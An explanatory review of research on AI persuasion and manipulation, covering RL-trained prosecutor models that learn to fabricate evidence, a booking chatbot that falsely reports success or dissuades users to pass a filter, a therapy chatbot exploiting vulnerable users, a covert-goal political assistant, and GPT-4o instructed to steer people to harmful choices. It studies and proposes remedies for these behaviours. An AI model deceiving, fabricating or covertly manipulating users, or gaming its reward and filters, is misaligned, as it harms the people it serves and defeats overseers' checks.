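### Inventing evidence at the Old Bailey

In an open debate, a checker can easily confuse an invented fact with an obscure true one. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this by giving the model a fixed list of evidence. They took 1,121 training cases and 100 test cases from records of Old Bailey trials between 1674 and 1913. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion weights played the prosecutor and made three speeches in each case. A larger Qwen model played the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each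 speech. The juror was either neutral, starting at 50%, or stubborn, starting at 10% with instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

The reward was the rise in the juror's estimated probability of guilt from start to finish, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers trained the senders with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same case. They did not ask for dishonesty, and the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about the evidence.

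Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt by an average of 49 percentage points, and the larger one raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, enough to move a juror from 10% to about 96% sure of guilt. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per case to more than six. After training, nearly every case presented to a stubborn juror contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with 73% of those presented to a neutral juror. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although the court's records end in 1913.

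The model also distorted real evidence more often and increasingly told the juror what probability to believe. The fabrication carried over to tasks the model had not been trained on. When the larger model had to sell a house or give nutrition advice, it made more than twice as many fabricated claims as before.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 simulated trials to find out which tactics the reward favoured, adjusting for the strength of each case and how each model had been prompted. Misrepresentation, fabrication and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of guilt. Logical argument was also associated with a higher probability. The model could therefore earn a high reward honestly, but it got no extra reward for doing so.

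The setup especially rewarded fabrication because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and no defence lawyer was there to object. Real people are less trusting. In the first political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims had almost no association with persuasion, so a model trained on those participants might have gained much less by inventing facts. The rise from one fabrication to six is best read as the result of a setup in which lies worked and carried no penalty.

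### Whether the model knows that it is fabricating

A language model that cites a document that doesn't exist may be lying or may have lost track of the evidence. Researchers usually call the first deception and the second hallucination. Fixing hallucination requires making the model better at checking its claims, whereas a model that can already tell a claim is false needs a different reward.

Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at each of three stages: before training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked the models at each stage whether the claims were true. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence list and judged the claim. In the in-role version, the researchers replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer.

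Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests they had become more blatant. But the models got worse at recognising a fixed set of fabrications as training went on. The models also made more mistakes in role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications come from a mixture of deception and hallucination.

The test can't show how often the model knowingly lied and how often it was mistaken. A model that answers a direct question correctly may not have used that knowledge while writing its speech. And a wrong answer in role could be a lie to the judge, since the model had just been trained to win convictions.

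The reasoning that models write before they answer is suggestive, but it doesn't settle the question either, because it may not be what produced the answer. When Williams and colleagues asked their therapy model to explain its motives on a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always wrote that harmful advice was for the user's own good. In one case it added that it needed to keep the user coming back.

### Instructions, good examples and better detection

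The easiest remedy is to tell the model what it may not do. Wei and colleagues added definitions of 31 allowed and 11 forbidden persuasion strategies to the prosecutor's prompt. They also fine-tuned the model on 614 transcripts in which an automated judge had found no forbidden strategies. The transcripts came from the model itself in one version and from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini in another. The table shows how much each step reduced the number of forbidden strategies per case before reinforcement learning began.

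| Remedy | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in the prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Definitions and the model's own good examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Definitions and GPT-5.4-mini's good examples | −45.1% | −16.4% |

Once reinforcement learning began rewarding belief change, the benefits wore off. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better than the rest, but they also began to return to forbidden strategies. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its speech.

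In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, an instruction to be accurate did make GPT-4o more truthful, probably because nobody then trained the model for persuasion under that instruction. A prompt can steer a model whose weights stay fixed, but it is a weak defence against training that keeps rewarding the opposite behaviour.

Wei and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination directly by giving the model extra practice, during reinforcement learning, at judging whether statements about a case were true. Some statements came from the evidence list and others were fabricated. To stop the model from relying on length or style, they added real items with one detail changed and real items that had been reworded. The model became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but it used nearly as many forbidden strategies per case as before.

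That result is evidence against hallucination as the main cause of the misconduct. If a model can nearly always recognise an invented claim and still behaves in much the same way, the main problem is a lack of incentive to stop.

### Penalties in the reward

Wei and colleagues supplied that reason by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that the automated judge found. Leaving out the small format bonus, the reward became

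reward = rise in belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies

Suppose the prosecutor tries two speeches in the same case. In the first, the prosecutor invents a witness and tells the juror to be 90% sure, which raises the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt by 0.76. In the second, the prosecutor sticks to the evidence and raises it by 0.40. Under the original reward, the dishonest speech earns more. With the penalty, it loses 0.60 for using two forbidden strategies and earns 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16, while the honest speech still earns 0.40, so training now makes the honest speech more likely.

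The penalty works only if it exceeds the reward gained from the misconduct. A speech that used a single forbidden strategy to reach a rise of 0.75 would score 0.45 and still beat the honest one. If the judge caught that strategy only half the time, the average penalty would be 0.15. The formula also counts each strategy once per case, so six fabrications incur the same penalty as one. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercive tactics more than false or distorted claims, although the researchers didn't test a penalty for each claim.

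| Training with the penalty (200 steps) | Model | Change in forbidden strategies per case | Change in the effect on the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions in the prompt | Smaller | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Definitions in the prompt | Larger | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Definitions and GPT-5.4-mini's good examples | Smaller | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Definitions and GPT-5.4-mini's good examples | Larger | −60.5% | +48.5% |

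The models became both more persuasive and better behaved, but their persuasiveness rose much less than under the original reward, which had increased the effect on belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The effect of good examples had worn off when they were used alone, but they helped when combined with the penalty, probably because they showed the model honest tactics that it would have been slow to discover.

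Some of the lost persuasion was not worth having, because the prosecutor had to seek a conviction in every case, even when the evidence was weak. In such cases, only fabrication could make a stubborn juror 96% sure.

A model could also learn to misbehave in ways that a fixed judge misses. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore train a monitor alongside the model and penalise the model only when a separate checker confirms the misbehaviour the monitor flagged. This reduced deception in small models. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict, before training starts, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, though so far only for small models on tasks such as code and school mathematics.

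A penalty may have little effect on a model that isn't learning from it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes simulated AI merchants that could lose reputation for making things up. Losing reputation alone barely changed how much they fabricated, but fabrication fell sharply when the loss also triggered a message prompting the merchant to reflect on the penalty.

### Safety data and filters

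Williams and colleagues tried two remedies without changing the reward. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy experiment. They improved the model's scores on public safety tests, however, so a company that relied on such tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

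The second remedy used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked well in every experiment. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter often let these conversations through, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking errors.

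In the therapy and political experiments, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A filter removes the worst examples but leaves the incentive in place, so training moves the model towards whatever gets through the filter. A penalty at least makes detected misconduct less rewarding than honest behaviour, but like a filter, it does not stop misconduct that the judge does not detect.

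### Penalising false beliefs instead of false statements

Judges that look for false statements will miss a chatbot that misleads people with true ones. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose measuring what the listener ends up believing. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of messages

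The distance adds up the listener's errors on each relevant fact. Suppose a sofa has a hardwood frame but its fabric wears out quickly. A customer starts out 50% sure that the frame is hardwood and 50% sure that the fabric will last, so each error is 0.5 and the total is 1. The chatbot talks only about craftsmanship, and the customer becomes 90% sure that the fabric will last. The fabric error rises to 0.9 and the total to 1.4, so the chatbot counts as misleading by this measure, although it said nothing false.

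The measure also has a flaw, because a true belief can cancel out a false one. If the chatbot also makes the customer 90% sure about the hardwood frame, the error for the frame falls to 0.1. The total error returns to 1 and the chatbot's score is zero, although the customer is still wrong about the fabric. An owner could avoid this by penalising false beliefs about each fact separately.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 simulated conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, while the correlations for four other measures ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. With so few conversations, its lead over the second-best measure could be due to chance.

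They then used the measure to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose task was to get a simulated buyer to view a house. The table compares some of the results. Higher task rewards and lower deception scores are better.

| Model | Task reward | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama chatbot | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained only for task reward (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
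| Trained for task reward and low deception (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained for low deception (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Williams and colleagues used KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples. Training with PPO cut the deception score by 77.6%. The researchers write that this didn't significantly harm task performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Greater honesty may not have caused the drop, since the model trained only for task reward ended up just as low. The training seems to have worked poorly on this task, so it's hard to estimate how much honesty reduces task reward.

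Abdulhai and colleagues halved the deception score by fine-tuning on filtered conversations, with almost no downside. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of good examples faded only after further training that rewarded persuasion, which Abdulhai and colleagues did not do. An owner who is content to train a chatbot by imitation alone may therefore get a fairly honest one.

Prompting models to be truthful gave mixed results. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's score improved from 0.48 to 0.33 (lower is better), while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's got slightly worse, rising from 0.67 to 0.75.

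### Automated judges and simulated people

In Wei and colleagues' main experiments, the same Qwen model played the juror and identified the forbidden strategies, which determined the penalties. If that model tends to mistake a certain kind of made-up evidence for real evidence, such evidence will both persuade the juror and escape the penalty. Training would then favour it, and the researchers' measurements would miss it. The results were similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, so they probably don't depend on one juror's quirks, but that test doesn't rule out mistakes by the model that identifies forbidden strategies.

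Doctoral students also reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 simulated trials and agreed with 95% of them. Two of the four model versions in this sample were trained with the penalty, so the agreement is reassuring about the claim that penalties reduce misconduct. But the reviewers could see the judge's answer before giving their own, which tends to increase agreement. The sample also included no models trained on belief change alone, which produced more than six fabrications per case.

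The models in these experiments were far smaller than leading models. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. A more capable model might need to make up less to be persuasive, or it might be better at finding lies that a judge misses.

All three experiments that rewarded influence trained their models on simulated reactions, which may differ from those of real people. Feedback from real users can probably teach a model bad behaviour too, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 suggests.

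The sofa shop, like the prosecutor, has a list of facts that most persuaders lack. Software can check what the chatbot says about frames, fabrics and stock against the shop's product database and penalise any claim the database doesn't support. A political campaign has no complete list of true statements about immigration or tax, so its judge would have to decide many disputed claims. Even the shop's check would miss misleading omissions. To catch those, the shop would need to ask some customers what they believed about the sofa before they bought it.

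## How much influence survives in ordinary use

Most of the experiments on political opinions paid people to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, a campaign or company first has to get people to talk about its subject at all. Its average effect on a whole population is roughly

share of people reached × average effect on the people reached

if everyone else stays the same. Paid experiments fix the first number at 100% and measure the second. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both. They gave thousands of people an AI assistant to use for whatever they liked, and instructed it to argue covertly with some of them about one policy.

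### An assistant with a hidden goal

The researchers built their own assistant to resemble a commercial product, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option for harder tasks. In the summer of 2026, 4,423 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota signed up. Those who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences from it.

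People first spent four weeks getting used to the assistant. The researchers paid them to complete weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 most active people into three groups for eight weeks. Of these, 1,422 got the covert arguments, 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant, and 632 kept the ordinary assistant but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

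The policy was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. When a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, the assistant was supposed to mention the policy and argue against the user's earlier view of it in one or two sentences. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.

Velez and colleagues chose a policy that they expected few people to have firm views on and that everyday conversation could lead to. Questions about everyday money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform and economic problems another 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

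### The effect after eight weeks

The table shows how far people moved towards the side the assistant argued, with plausible ranges in brackets. The yes-or-no item was about a payment of $1,500 a month, and the researchers counted neutral answers as "no".

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
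| Attitude, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no item, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for a shift in attitudes in the intended direction, and it gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given 0.05, right at the usual threshold. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect, and chance could easily explain the one-point change on the yes-or-no item.

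The study is therefore better evidence against a large covert effect than for a small one. Even the top of the plausible range, 0.069, is about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the assistant mention basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page for all three groups. These changes brought the final share in the covert group to 60%.

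If only the exposed users were affected, the average effect among them was

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations.

This estimate assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never encountered the topic, and it counts any mention as exposure. Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting only people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who met this definition by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.136.

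By either calculation, low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert arguments had been as persuasive as an open conversation, reaching about half the users would have produced an average effect of about 0.18, five times the actual figure.

The arguments were also short. In a typical conversation where the topic came up, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more. Even they averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the comparison can't show what frequent exposure would do.

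The two effects were also measured after different delays. People answered the final questions minutes after the open conversation, but often weeks after the last covert argument. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for covert argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 when the researchers widened the window to seven days. This pattern is consistent with the effect fading, but the comparison isn't randomised, because people's own use of the assistant determined who was in these groups.

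The researchers cancelled the follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, about four times the covert effect rather than ten times.

Hiding the goal was probably not the main obstacle. In a pilot during the familiarisation period, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03, which could be chance, nine weeks after the instructions ended. The pilot's instructions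 were more forceful, allowing long arguments and discouraging any mention of harms, but attitudes still shifted without people being told that the assistant had a goal.

### The risk of being noticed

A company could reach more people by having its chatbot bring up the topic more often. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as an example of influence too blatant to stay hidden. The episode provides no evidence about whether the claims changed anyone's opinion.

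Users in the experiment noticed even the restrained version. The covert group agreed slightly more than people with the ordinary assistant that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (0.12 points). They were also less inclined to keep using it (0.14 points) or recommend it to a friend (0.13 points). But the two groups trusted their assistants about equally and sent about the same number of messages during the eight weeks. Since the researchers paid participants for regular use, the message count is weak evidence of whether ordinary customers would have left.

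More forceful arguments would probably have been less popular. The researchers took 437 real opening messages to which the assistant had replied with a covert argument, and generated a second reply to each with instructions to persuade openly. They scored both with a reward model that predicts which replies people prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the open reply also raised basic income. Training on users' ratings might therefore make a chatbot bring up politics less often. However, the scores are a model's predictions, and the users never saw the second replies.

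### Open persuasion in elections

An open approach gives up secrecy in exchange for a much larger effect on each person who agrees to talk. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users accept an open conversation, and it moves them by 21 percentage points. Across all users, the change is

0.05 × 21 = 1.05 percentage points,

about the same as the estimate for eight weeks of covert argument. In an electorate of a million people, that would be 10,500 people.

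The calculation assumes that the people who accept are as easy to persuade as the paid participants, that the other 95% don't change, and that the effect lasts until the vote. The first assumption is doubtful, because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are likely to be more politically engaged, and politically engaged people's attitudes tend to be harder to change. The third is also doubtful, because the effects faded quickly in the British experiments.

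The 5% may also be too high. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if every reply had led to a conversation with a 21-point effect, the average effect on those targeted would have been 0.36 points. An assistant that people already use might do better than an unexpected text from a campaign, but that is a guess.

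Voters in real elections do respond to such conversations once they take part. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. The chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred its candidate and had a larger effect on those who initially opposed that candidate. The experiments in Canada and Poland had similar results.

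These experiments show that chatbots can move opinions on more than obscure policies. However, the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the researchers measured their stated voting intentions rather than their votes. The experiments also don't show how many voters would have started such a conversation on their own.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is only 25% to 52%, even though generating the messages costs almost nothing, because campaigns still have to pay to reach voters.

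Figures on what people discuss with chatbots support the argument. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A wider category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%.

But a small share of conversations can reach a much larger share of people. In the covert group, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, yet 60% of users encountered it at least once because they averaged 65 conversations each. Someone who rarely discusses politics with a chatbot may still ask about a candidate once before voting, and that conversation could affect their vote.

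Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, but they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots because the ads were not conversations and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. A four-point polling error would also hide a one-point effect.

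Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some operators used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful covert campaign might be harder to find.

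*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also predicts that most people will continue to see little political news, even with widespread AI use. It predicts larger effects from AI helping groups that previously couldn't produce much content, and from governments shaping the models' output.

### Where people are already paying attention

The bottleneck matters less when people come to a conversation wanting to hear about the subject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to write replies from several accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, without users' knowledge or consent. The accounts seem to have ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing people's minds. Some pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The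 researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

The ranking is hard to interpret because a percentile compares the accounts with other users but doesn't measure how many people they persuaded. The invented identities may also have been more persuasive than the arguments, and the forum's users were unusually willing to listen. Linch agrees with sceptics that AI has had little visible influence outside experiments, but considers this experiment more realistic than most because people who use AI to manipulate others are unlikely to follow ethical rules.

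People also ask chatbots for advice about their own lives. Gorodnichenko and Heil (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. They mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. The researchers arranged these conversations too, but many people would raise household budgets themselves.

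An advertiser can use such questions without changing the subject, since a customer who asks which sofa to buy is already discussing a purchase. According to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already put ads in their AI assistants by January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would soon test them in the free version of ChatGPT.

A shop's chatbot is still limited by how many visitors use it. In Tannenbaum's trial of Javo, only about 8% of visitors wrote to the chatbot, so any effect on them was about a twelfth as large when averaged over all visitors. A companion app has less of this problem, because talking to the chatbot is the product. If its owner wants users to stay longer or pay for extras, the chatbot has many chances to influence them.

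### What an average can hide

An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that 5% of people moved by 0.68 and the rest not at all. The two cases are similar for a close referendum, but the second would be far more worrying if the chatbot were encouraging people to gamble or stop taking medication.

Velez and colleagues looked for differences between groups and found few clear ones. The covert effect was 0.060 among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among those who hadn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment was too small to reveal much about rare kinds of users. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users, it learned to exploit a vulnerable 2% of them, and 2% of the covert group in Velez and colleagues' experiment would be only about 28 people.

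The study was also narrow, testing only one policy over eight weeks. The choice of policy, the payments and the added news stories made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. But the researchers changed only the system prompt and kept the arguments brief, which limited the persuasion, and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive information. A company could also fine-tune its model to persuade, choose biased sources for web searches or push a general political outlook across many subjects. Pushing a general outlook would create more opportunities to persuade users, but it would also give outside auditors more chances to detect the bias by sending the chatbot the same questions over time.

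The participants were registered voters who had answered an email invitation and kept up with weekly surveys or tasks. They included no children and probably few people who were in a mental health crisis or talked to a chatbot for hours every night.

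## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The assistant in Velez and colleagues' experiment hid its goal and barely changed anyone's mind, while a single open conversation had about ten times the effect. Many people would still object more to the hidden version, so manipulation can't simply mean effective influence. Philosophers disagree about how to define it, partly because people use the word for very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, lists ten tactics that someone might use on a friend, including exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and threatening to sulk. All ten lie between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

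### Three definitions

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation*, discusses advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers, which fits this definition well. A teenager who doesn't know that an advertiser targeted them for a weakness can't guard against the influence.

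Guilt trips and nagging are counterexamples to the view that manipulation has to be hidden, because the target usually notices them. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the reason for it.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways, by making him believe a lie, dwell on a handkerchief and feel unjustified jealousy.

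On this account, the ideals that count are the influencer's own, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it "influencer-centered". A salesman who sincerely believes that his sofas cure back pain is therefore mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which he might also be manipulative.

Nagging is also a problem for Noggle's account, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. The wider account covers a parent who gives in and regrets it, but not one who decides that a quiet evening is worth the money.

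Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement or action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective choice. This covers both hidden tactics, such as a false countdown timer, and open ones, such as a tearful plea, since either can rush someone into deciding without stopping to think.

However, many harmless influences also work without much reflection. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs put people off smoking without giving them any new information, and candidates dress up for interviews although a suit is little guide to how well they will do the job. The word "sufficiently" allows Sunstein to exclude such cases, but someone then has to decide how much reflection is enough.

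Other philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen, for example, argues that an act is more manipulative the more typical features of manipulation it has, such as exploiting a weakness, lacking transparency and having effects the person doesn't want.

### When nobody intends it

Noggle's original definition of manipulation requires an attempt to influence someone, and Susser and colleagues also describe manipulation as something a person does intentionally. A trained model can produce the same influence without anyone intending it. For example, Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to encourage gambling in the few users who rewarded it for doing so, though nobody had told it to.

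One could say that the chatbot manipulated people anyway, or that it did something similar that needs another name. The philosopher Michael Klenk defends a third answer, that manipulation is careless influence, where the manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals good reasons to the other person. By that standard, an owner who rewards a chatbot only for sales has already been careless about how it sells. This makes it easier to hold the owner responsible. But a careless owner might end up with an honest chatbot by luck, so carelessness in training can't be the whole test.

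*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on manipulation that designers don't intend. It proposes looking at incentives, intent, covertness and harm, without settling on a definition.

A model has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes. For the sofa shop, it might run from the chatbot's reply to the customer's belief that the price is about to rise, then to a sale, then to the reward. Because the path from reply to reward passes through the customer's belief, the chatbot has an incentive to change that belief. It may never act on the incentive, for example because training was too short for it to learn to lie. A model can also manipulate without any incentive, by imitating manipulative people in the text it learned from.

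Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system's behaviour reflects some process of reasoning or planning about how to reach its objective. They are not claiming that the system has a mind. One possible test is whether it changes its tactics when their effects change. The therapy chatbot gave sensible advice to users who didn't reward harmful replies, which hints at intent, but it could also have learned a fixed response to certain cues. Researchers have no agreed test for distinguishing intent from a learned response of this kind.

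Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't accept it has been coerced. The claim about coercion is hard to believe, because they also describe coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. Someone who recognises a companion app's guilt trip and resents it can still close the app.

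Harm is the hardest to measure. Whether the person would have been better off without the system's influence depends on what would have happened instead. The sofa shop's customer might otherwise have used a neutral chatbot, a competitor's chatbot or none at all. People would also disagree about which changes in political opinion were harmful.

Incentives are the most useful of the four to a developer, because a developer can examine and change a reward before training starts. Carroll and colleagues expect such incentives to cause much of the manipulation that models learn in practice. They also insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, regardless of what the systems can be said to intend.

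### Harm from the process and from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm, which is damage to someone's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, which comes from what they go on to believe or do. Similarly, Sunstein objects to manipulation mainly because it fails to respect people's autonomy and because it may lead them to choices that benefit the manipulator instead of themselves.

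Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, a chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. In El-Sayed and colleagues' view, manipulation always involves process harm, even when the result is good.

They focus on the process of persuasion because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, and the company can't always tell them apart. The riskiest techniques in their ranking are deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting and guilt-tripping. Building rapport, seeming human and rearranging options are in the middle, and personalisation is the least risky.

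They admit that the ranking isn't exact, and personalisation shows why. Tailoring an argument to someone's concerns can be respectful, but the therapy chatbot caused harm by tailoring harmful advice to the users who would reward it. El-Sayed and colleagues recognise that personalisation can make riskier techniques more effective, so a company that checked each technique separately could miss the effect of combining them.

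The idea of process harm also depends on the disputed claim that manipulation undermines autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away a person's choice, since the manipulator is usually counting on them to make one. A defender of the idea could reply that a choice based on false information is less likely to get the person what they want, even if the choice is still theirs.

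### Assistants told to steer people wrong

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured manipulation by whether people ended up preferring worse options. They asked 233 people in China and on Prolific to imagine three decisions each. About half got shopping decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the rest got emotional problems, such as a falling-out with a friend. Each decision came with four options, one that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful.

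Participants rated the options before and after exchanging at least ten messages with GPT-4o. A neutral version of the assistant was told to help the user find the most suitable option. A second version was told to steer the user subtly away from the best option while appearing neutral, and was promised 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option. A third version also got a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

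| Result | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: "negative shift" | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: best option a top choice at the end | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Emotional: "negative shift" | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: best option a top choice at the end | 66% | 37% | 40% |

The paper reports the negative shifts, although its abstract gives slightly different figures for shopping. A negative shift means moving from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another, so people who stuck with a harmful choice aren't counted. The figures for the best option, which come from adding up the paper's other categories, are easier to interpret and show an equally clear effect.

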